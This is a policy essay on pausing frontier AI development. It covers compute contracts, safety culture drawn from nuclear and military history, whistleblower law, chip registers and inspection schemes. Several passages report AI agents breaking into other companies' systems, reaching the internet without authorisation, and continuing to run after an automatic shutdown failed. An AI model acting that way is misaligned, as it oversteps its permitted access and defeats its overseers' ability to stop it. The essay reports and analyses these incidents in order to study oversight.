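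Customers would gain at first, because the company would have 56 per cent more chips to serve them. In Gan's model this makes the service only about 25 per cent more valuable, since each additional chip adds less than the one before. Customers would lose later, because better models would arrive more slowly. The company would need enough demand to use the extra chips, which is more likely if its competitors can't offer a stronger model either.

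### What stopping costs

Revenue would probably not collapse at the start of a pause, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. A pause would threaten its growth more than its current sales, particularly if a company outside the agreement released something better.

Long compute contracts make the loss of growth more serious. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's computing agreements over the 11 months to August were worth up to $517 billion. Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can meet them only if it grows a great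 deal or raises more money from investors.

Anthropic rents SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres for up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day, and presumably owes most of that whether or not it uses the chips. If a pause left half of them idle for six months, Anthropic would pay up to $3.75 billion for unused chips. It could reduce the loss by using those chips to serve customers, as the compute minimums require.

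A joint pause would protect each company's position relative to the others, but they would still owe rent and loan payments. Companies would therefore have good reason to ask for longer payment schedules before agreeing to stop. A government ban on training might excuse a company from some contracts, but probably not from its lease, because the ban would not prevent it from paying rent.

Investors have bought shares expecting rapid growth, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Once it does, its managers will have to explain any long pause to many more shareholders. But an uncontrolled model could also destroy the company's value. OpenAI went ahead with tighter security even though it said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers. A company of this size can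 afford a two-week pause, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether it would accept a six-month one.

Some of the safest schedules would be the hardest for a private company to survive. In one of Gan's policies, a laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months and then carries out the development it would otherwise have done. Customers lose only 4.1 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, but they receive nothing during those 7.5 months. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic would need about $42 billion to replace the sales it lost in that time.

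### Pressures on a state project

A state project could survive months without customers because it would have no shareholders and taxpayers could cover the cost of idle staff and chips, as they covered nearly all the cost of the Los Alamos suspension in 2004. If the project rented data centres from private companies, the government could still pay the rent.

Its leaders would face political pressures instead. Like the managers of the Manhattan Project, they would worry about justifying the money they had spent, especially after a year without a new model. Military users might also object if they were relying on the next model. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project's incentives would favour staff with less cautious views of the risk.

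The President's attitude would matter more in a state project than it does now. After OpenAI paused in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. OpenAI could pause despite his view because it was a private company. In a state project, he could press the board to restart or ask Congress to change the board's powers.

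Congress could make a pause easier by guaranteeing the project's budget for several years, whether its staff were training stronger models or studying the ones they had. Managers could then order a halt without fear of losing the next year's funding.

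## Making sure staff report danger and obey a stop order

A board or a president can only order a stop after hearing that something is wrong, and the order only works if staff obey it. Both depend on a laboratory's safety culture, which is easiest to judge by what people do. In a good safety culture, staff report near misses, meaning mistakes that could have caused harm but didn't. Managers answer objections and sometimes change their plans because of them, and they don't fire people for stopping work over a false alarm.

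Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which they think is a better measure of control than the number of stops. They also cite Toyota's rule that any factory worker may pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

Such a rule would disrupt an AI laboratory less than one might expect. If each of 1,000 staff wrongly halted training for an hour once every five years, there would be 200 false alarms a year. Even if each one stopped all the laboratory's training, the laboratory would lose only about 2.3 per cent of its training time. A bigger worry is that people might start to ignore alarms after enough false ones.

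### Whether good habits can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. The parts of these technologies interact in ways nobody foresees, which Perrow called complexity, and failures spread faster than people can respond, which he called tight coupling. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators cut the emergency cooling when the reactor needed it, and part of the core melted.

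Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need people who follow orders at once. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied some organisations that seemed to manage it, including air traffic control and Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they write that even the most junior sailor on a flight deck must suspend flying, without asking a superior, if he sees a danger. Nobody penalises him if he is wrong. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where it could have damaged an aircraft. Planes already in the air diverted to land bases until the crew found it, and the next day his officers commended him at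 a ceremony.

Scott Sagan tested both views against the record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

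Sagan also found that military commands tended to blame individuals and hide mistakes, so they learned little from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte objected that his group had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never claimed that they would be free of accidents.

None of these researchers was writing about frontier AI. The table extends their arguments to the two structures that differ most.

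| | Single centralised laboratory | Federated network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory (Perrow, Sagan) | A failure can spread through shared systems, and leaders have reasons to hide it | Failures stay local if laboratories share few systems, but nobody can make all of them respond quickly |
| High-reliability research (La Porte, Rochlin, Roberts) | Committed leaders with enough money for training and backups can make accidents rare | Results depend on the leaders of each laboratory, so some will be much safer than others |

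Perrow classed research firms and universities as loosely coupled, because a delay in one project rarely endangers another. An AI agent in training looks much more like the nuclear reactors he classed as tightly coupled. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, an agent's run continued for hours.

Aircraft carrier crews also understand the dangers of their work better than frontier AI researchers do. The crews have launched aircraft thousands of times and know most of what can go wrong, whereas the researchers are building things nobody has built before. A central laboratory could copy the rule that anyone may stop the work, but it would lack that experience.

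### Companies that suffer from one another's accidents

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realised that a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is a history of the institute.

INPO's teams include staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The teams visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a grade. The institute keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak freely, but it shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A company with a poor grade may also pay more for insurance.

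A typical American nuclear plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules over this period, so the improvement can't be attributed to INPO alone.

Pressure from other operators was not enough to correct the problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the NRC closed it in March 1987, after learning that staff were sleeping on duty. In early 1988, with the plant still shut, INPO's president told its owner that the company's culture needed major changes. The owner's two top executives soon left. INPO's visits also did not prevent a failure at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel.

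AI companies have a similar reason to watch one another, because an accident at one brings scrutiny to the rest. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic might never have searched its records if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own incident.

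But American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they wouldn't lose customers by showing a visitor from another company how they worked. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Google's engineers watch a training run. An outside organisation could send inspectors who work for none of the companies, though they might know less about how the work is done in practice.

A network could make such visits a condition of membership. A national champion might have no domestic peer to learn from, and a single centralised laboratory would have none. Either could exchange visitors with foreign laboratories, but only if its government trusted them with its secrets.

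### Secrecy in the US weapons complex

During the Manhattan Project, staff at Oak Ridge in Tennessee handled uranium without being told what it was for. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to inspect the site, recalled that they were storing it in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. They did not know that water made uranium more dangerous, because the Army had kept the relevant physics secret. The officer in charge agreed to explain the physics to them after Feynman insisted that Los Alamos could not otherwise vouch for the plant's safety. The staff had followed the rules, but they could not report the danger because they did not know enough to recognise it.

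Secrecy also kept bad news from people at the top. In 1988, a congressional inquiry made public a memo listing 30 serious incidents since the 1950s at the Savannah River reactors, which made material for nuclear weapons. Officials at the Department of Energy in Washington said they had never heard of the incidents. DuPont, which ran the reactors, said it had told the department's local office. The department blamed a habit, dating from the Manhattan Project, of treating any disclosure of an accident as a threat to national security.

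Congress created the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board the same year. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, but it can't order a site to close. One of its inquiries concerned Hanford in Washington State, where contractors were building a plant to treat waste from making plutonium. In July 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer, lost his post on the project shortly after raising a long list of technical concerns. The board interviewed 45 people and concluded in 2011 that managers were discouraging staff from reporting safety problems. The department later suspended construction of parts of the plant because of unresolved technical problems. Tamosaitis's employer denied retaliating against him, but paid $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit.

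A centralised AI project would probably have to be at least as secretive as the weapons complex, since a thief could copy its model weights, unlike a warhead. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel for dissent that must resolve each complaint as well as record it. A representative would argue the case so that the complainant could stay anonymous. In a small, compartmented team, though, colleagues might easily guess who had complained.

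Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 for intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A similar system would help an AI project only if the people closest to the model could recognise a warning, which the staff at Oak Ridge could not do.

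### Weak sites in a network

Sites are hard to compare when some report incidents more fully than others, as biosafety laboratories show. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with the most dangerous listed germs and toxins sent 727 reports of possible losses or releases to the CDC. These included 11 infections of laboratory workers. The annual number of reports rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010. Most of the increase probably came from better reporting, since the laboratories almost certainly did not become 17 times as dangerous in six years.

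What happened to Texas A&M University gave laboratories one reason to report more. A worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in February 2006. The law required the university to report the infection immediately, but it did so only in April 2007, after a campaign group asked for its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed germs, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. Before it reported the infection, Texas A&M would have looked safer in the statistics than a laboratory that reported every spill.

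Reporting is even less complete across countries. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2023) searched for published accounts of laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021 and found 309 infected people. The real number is surely higher, because many laboratories never publish their accidents.

Even a well-publicised accident may not make the other members of a network improve. The SARS virus infected a laboratory worker in Singapore in September 2003 and another in Taipei that December. The World Health Organization urged countries to check how their laboratories handled the virus. The following spring, researchers in Beijing caught it at an institute that had not properly killed the virus in its samples. They infected others, and one researcher's mother died. Nobody had the authority to make all the laboratories holding the virus prove that they were safe before continuing.

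An AI network could have the same weakness. If a pause depended on each member reporting its own breaches, the careless members would appear to comply best. The network would need its own investigators or random checks of each member's records.

### What staff have said about AI companies

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Coxon's claim that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but considered it inadequate given the pressure they were under. According to Coxon, researchers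 can see the hazards but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A senior employee could evidently say this in public and stay, which is a good sign that Anthropic tolerates dissent. It is weaker evidence about whether dissent changes what the company does.

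David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI, published in The Atlantic on 3 October, was more about how the company worked. Robinson had helped draft its rules on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes his objection to releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards after problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures".

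Perrow would have agreed about the failures, but Robinson thinks companies can avoid disasters by copying the safeguards used at nuclear plants. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot be catastrophic. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests.

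Some readers suspected that employees raise ethical objections only once they are rich. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes one reader who wanted everyone leaving on principle to disclose their shares. Coxon, however, gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. Part of Korbak's job was to talk to METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-ins. He said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

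ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared their dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but thought OpenAI should say what kind of information was involved.

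Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three, it may have frightened others who work with evaluators. The companies' plan to admit embedded evaluators depends on staff being willing to talk to them. Before the evaluators arrive, each company could write down what its staff may tell them, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command settle disputes.

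### What has been measured

| Behaviour | What people say | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising warnings | Robinson says OpenAI does not take enough care | OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July |
| Stopping work | OpenAI says it pauses when it needs to | Two pauses and a cancelled launch in 2026, but also a failed automatic shutdown |
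| Answering dissent | The dismissed researchers say colleagues are now less willing to speak; OpenAI denies punishing dissent | Three dismissals, with no public account of what information was involved |
| Admitting mistakes | Coxon says neither company is acting responsibly | OpenAI let METR investigate, and Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own records |

The record is mixed and mostly concerns two companies. It comes largely from the companies themselves, so a rival that discloses less could have a cleaner record despite a worse culture, as Texas A&M did.

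Independent assessments have mainly examined documents. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their published policies and survey answers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, C+. Google DeepMind got C, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba got D−. The two top companies then disclosed the best-known break-ins of 2026. The other companies may have looked less carefully for incidents of their own, so these disclosures don't prove the grades wrong, but the grades are weak evidence of how staff behave in an emergency.

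Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a survey of staff at American nuclear plants with the plants' safety records. Plants where staff described a stronger safety culture tended to have better records at the time of the survey, though the link with later performance was less clear. An outside body could run a similar anonymous survey at each AI company and compare the answers with how quickly staff reported problems in surprise drills.

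### Legal protection for people who speak up

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the developer is doing about the problem.

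The protection has gaps that matter for a pause. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it may leave out a researcher like Coxon who trains models. It does not cover warnings to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. It also might not cover an employee who reports that the company is secretly breaking a voluntary pause, because the breach might not be a crime or an immediate danger. A pause agreement could fill this last gap by requiring each company to protect anyone who reports a breach to the body that oversees the agreement.

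Legal protection for staff who report danger varies by country. British law protects workers at Google DeepMind in London who report dangers to health and safety, and since August the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. A network spread over several countries would therefore protect its staff unequally unless its members agreed on a common standard.

In a secret American project, staff could not lawfully take classified information to the press. Existing law protects employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" through approved channels. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes lowering that standard to a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This makes sense for AI because the most worried people often cannot say exactly what will go wrong.

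### Leaving for a rival

AI researchers can usually find another job easily, so they have less to fear from objecting. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and Coxon moved between the same two companies. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. A company that loses good people over safety has a practical reason to listen to those who remain.

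But a company can become less careful when staff can easily leave. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, which removes its strongest critics. If cautious researchers gather at one or two companies, the others will have fewer people willing to report a breach or refuse an order to resume work, and a pause needs such people at every company.

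Staff moves between companies become more dangerous once only some developers have paused. Researchers who are bored, or afraid of falling behind, could take years of experience to a company that is still training models. Some may go abroad. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent made former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist.

Companies have few good ways to stop staff from leaving for competitors. California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind can use such contracts in London, where Business Insider reported in 2025 that it was paying some staff to stay out of work for up to a year. Companies could promise not to hire from one another, but the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over such promises in 2010. A promise between companies in the pause also would not stop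 those outside it from hiring their staff, which is the main concern. Companies would do better to keep people by giving them interesting safety research and protecting their pay, much as stockpile stewardship kept weapons designers at work after nuclear testing stopped.

A single centralised laboratory would end most of this movement within a country. It would stop researchers from taking their skills to a domestic rival, but it would also stop them from using the threat of leaving for one. Coxon chose to leave the industry altogether, whereas anyone who resigned on principle from a central laboratory would have to, and, like Joseph Rotblat, might be unable to explain why.

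Some people in secret state programmes could make themselves heard only by leaving the country. The Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A centralised AI project could give its staff a much easier option by guaranteeing anyone who objects to the work an equally well-paid job with the body that inspects the project. They would keep their security clearance, and the inspectors would gain someone who knows where to look.

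## Checking that everyone has stopped

Once the stop orders have gone out, each party to a pause needs to know whether the others have stopped the work they declared and whether they are doing any work they did not declare.

Concentrating research makes declared work easier to check, because inspectors have fewer buildings to visit and fewer sets of records to read. It helps much less in finding hidden projects. A state with one fully inspected laboratory could still run another inside a military base, and inspectors would have to find it by tracing what it uses, mainly chips, electricity and skilled people.

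A government can prove that it owns a chip by showing it, but it can't prove that it owns no others, so the search for hidden chips never quite ends. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this problem among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the country being checked. A country can take satellite pictures alone, but it needs permission to send inspectors, and it needs an agreement on hardware to rely on devices built into chips.

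### A register of chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, contains a draft treaty that would give each country 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, place it in a site that inspectors can visit, and register its location, type and serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

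Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to register anything. The registration threshold also fits the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s running efficiently take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

New chips would be fairly easy to track. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at its factories could record each chip and follow it to a data centre.

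In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a five-year pause, the United States and China agree on a similar system in 2029. Chip factories, buyers and data centres register with their governments and accept inspections, and buyers need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that American rules from January 2026 already require chip makers to check their customers' identity and security, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China.

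Existing chips are harder to account for. Lohn (2026) told a US commission in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. The Chinese government could probably find most of them, but the United States would have to trust it to report them all.

Even an honest government can lose track of dangerous material. After smallpox was eradicated, the world's governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of it, apparently from the 1950s, and tests showed that two still contained live virus. The vials had gone unnoticed because they needed no upkeep. A crate of unused AI chips would be just as easy to overlook, but its owner would have to plug the chips in to train a model, which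 would create evidence.

### Inside the declared data centres

If a pause required companies to switch off all their chips, inspectors could check this by counting the chips, installing cameras and reading electricity meters. But most proposals let companies keep serving customers, so inspectors would have to tell whether a chip in use is running an existing model or training a new one.

Inspectors could check for training by measuring how much data moves between the racks that hold the chips. Running a model requires little data to move between racks, since it mostly involves receiving questions and sending answers. In ordinary training, the racks continually exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion weights, one update might be a terabyte. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending that update would take 28 hours instead of less than a second.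 Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so the limit would slow training but not prevent it.

Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving the racks and repeat a random sample of the computations on another machine. If the operator says a rack is answering customers but it is doing something else, the results won't match. If inspectors repeat one computation in every thousand, the chance of missing all of *n* false ones is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 1,000 and about 5 per cent for 3,000. A large training run would need far more than 3,000 computations.

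According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, verifying only totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the share of compute used for training, probably won't be enough between rivals. Better tools would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), so a pause that began sooner would depend more on people.

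The MIRI draft would station American and Chinese inspectors at any site where a developer wanted to do a medium-sized training run. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing after seeing the code and data, and none could take a storage device out of the building. Embedded auditors, like the evaluators in Amodei's plan, could learn more than visitors because they would see job lists, budgets and internal messages. They might notice that a large new "customer" was the company's own research team. They would also need an agreed list of permitted work, since one side may regard an experiment as harmless maintenance and the other as cheating, as could have happened with the hydronuclear experiments of 1960.

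The Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, shows how much can happen at sites that outsiders know about. Much of the work moved to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also made real vaccines and medicines. Satellites could photograph its institutes, but the treaty provided for no inspections, and the equipment for growing bacteria looks much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon.

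In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after the defector Vladimir Pasechnik told them what to look for. Their hosts gave evasive answers, but the visitors saw test chambers that made little sense in a civilian institute. AI inspectors would similarly need both access to a data centre and help from someone who knows what it is really for.

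### Searching for undeclared sites

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building, a strong power connection and a way to get rid of heat. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies would easily find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and would probably find sites with 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Electricity use gives a sense of these sizes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. It had about 200,000 chips, so each needed about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would use 15 megawatts, as much as a large factory might. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing power will gradually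 become easier to hide.

A hidden project would also need researchers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and wants inspectors to interview them about their work. If there were 10,000, a hundred interviewers could see each one twice a year by doing four interviews a week each. A government could coach its scientists or forbid them to speak freely, so interviewers would learn most by comparing answers and asking about colleagues who had moved away.

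When researchers suddenly stop publishing or leave their jobs, it can be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb in secret. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a researcher's silence would be weaker evidence today. But it would still be suspicious if several leading researchers left their jobs at once.

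### What a small hidden share could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent untraced. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which China has 2 million. If China cheated by hiding 1.5 per cent of its own chips, it would have 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents. A single project that controlled 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would have 300,000.

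The table gives the training times for these stocks, using MIRI's assumption that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The power figures use the Colossus ratio.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations (the MIRI limit) | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 24 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 1.5 megawatts |
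| 30,000 | 9 hours | 39 days | 45 megawatts |
| 300,000 | 56 minutes | 4 days | 450 megawatts |

A hidden stock of 30,000 chips could exceed the MIRI limit in a working day. In about a day and a half, it could do as much training as was needed for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. These times hold only if all the chips are on one fast network, and a single site with 30,000 chips would be large enough for intelligence agencies to find. Spreading the chips over 30 small sites would make them harder to find but would also make training much slower, since methods for training on scattered hardware are still far behind those for a single site.

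Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That is compatible with the table, because training one model is only a small part of a research programme. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5 per cent of its rivals' compute works at about 12 per cent of their speed. If its compute grew as fast as theirs, research that took them 18 months would take the hidden project about 12 years.

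This reassurance depends on inspectors finding almost everything. If China hid all of its estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, it would have 3.3 per cent of the world's stock, and the 12 years would shrink to about eight. A hidden project of either size would be less of a threat to a six-month or two-year pause than to Plan A, because Plan A's controls have to last for more than a decade.

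### Research on better algorithms

Counting chips does not reveal research that makes each chip more useful. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued during a pause, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, which MIRI considers undesirable even if possible.

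Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A small team could invent something similar without using enough chips to attract attention.

The MIRI draft would allow medium-sized training runs to use only methods on an approved list, to help enforce its ban on frontier research. If inspectors found an unknown method in the code, they would have evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. They would be much less likely to catch someone who worked out an idea on paper and waited for the pause to end.

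Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. It aims to slow algorithmic progress but also requires companies to publish their research so that none can build a secret lead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter proposed restricting such knowledge to researchers with security clearances and placing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it without the other noticing.

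Neither side has a good way to check whether the other has made an algorithmic breakthrough. This matters more the longer the pause lasts. At the rate of progress MIRI cites, better algorithms would make hidden chips 1.7 times as useful after six months and 243 times as useful after five years. Negotiators could leave algorithm research out of a short pause without much risk, but a long pause would need some control over it.

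### Openness and the fear of attack

Governments also have reasons to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that two rivals can't make a deal if one needs more openness than the other can safely allow, even when both would prefer a deal. They find this problem in great-power competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

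Iraq had good reason to worry that inspections would be used for spying. US intelligence reportedly used the United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed many of those services' buildings. An honest government might therefore refuse an inspector for fear of spying, just as a guilty one might, which makes refusals hard to interpret.

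Systems that repeat AI computations pose a similar problem, because the inspectors' machine would handle the company's secrets. Engineers could limit its outgoing connection to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, leaking a trillion-weight model would take around 250 years, but a ten-page description of a new training method could leak in a few minutes. Wiping the machine and keeping it under joint guard would help, though the company would still have to trust equipment its rival had designed.

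Gathering chips into known sites also makes them easier to attack. MIRI sees this as partly an advantage, because a country that expects others to disable its data centres is less likely to break the agreement. Plan A relies on the threat even more. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres.

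The threat to destroy a cheat's data centres may not be believable. Forethought points out that if the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would probably respond in kind. China would lose its own data centres, and the Americans might already have copied their improved model elsewhere. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to join the race. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here stop them from punishing a cheat.

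A government that does believe the threat has a reason to spread out its chips or bury them. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under international inspection. Iraq then secretly tried to enrich uranium at other sites. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western governments revealed it in 2009. The United States bombed the plant in 2025, but burying it had made an attack much harder.

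A buried data centre would still need electricity and cooling, so inspectors could monitor it if its owner declared it. Spreading the chips across many sites would be more of a problem because inspectors would have more places to visit. A single laboratory on one campus is the easiest to watch, but its government could lose everything in one attack and so has the strongest reason to keep a secret reserve. Plan A deals with this by letting countries keep some chips switched off in storage, out of each other's reach. Parties to a shorter pause could do the same, provided inspectors counted and sealed the stored chips.

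### The agreement clock

Checking also has to be fast enough for the other side to respond to a violation. Gan uses a simple game to calculate how long two countries would keep paying for checks. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if it keeps the pause and 1.0 if both race openly. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own research and both get 1.0.

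If *p* is the probability that cheating is discovered in time, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Cheating stops being attractive when this value falls to 2.5, at which point *p* is about 32 per cent. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, although at that probability a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

The chance of discovery depends on the intensity of monitoring, *m*, and the length of the response window, *w*:

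*p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

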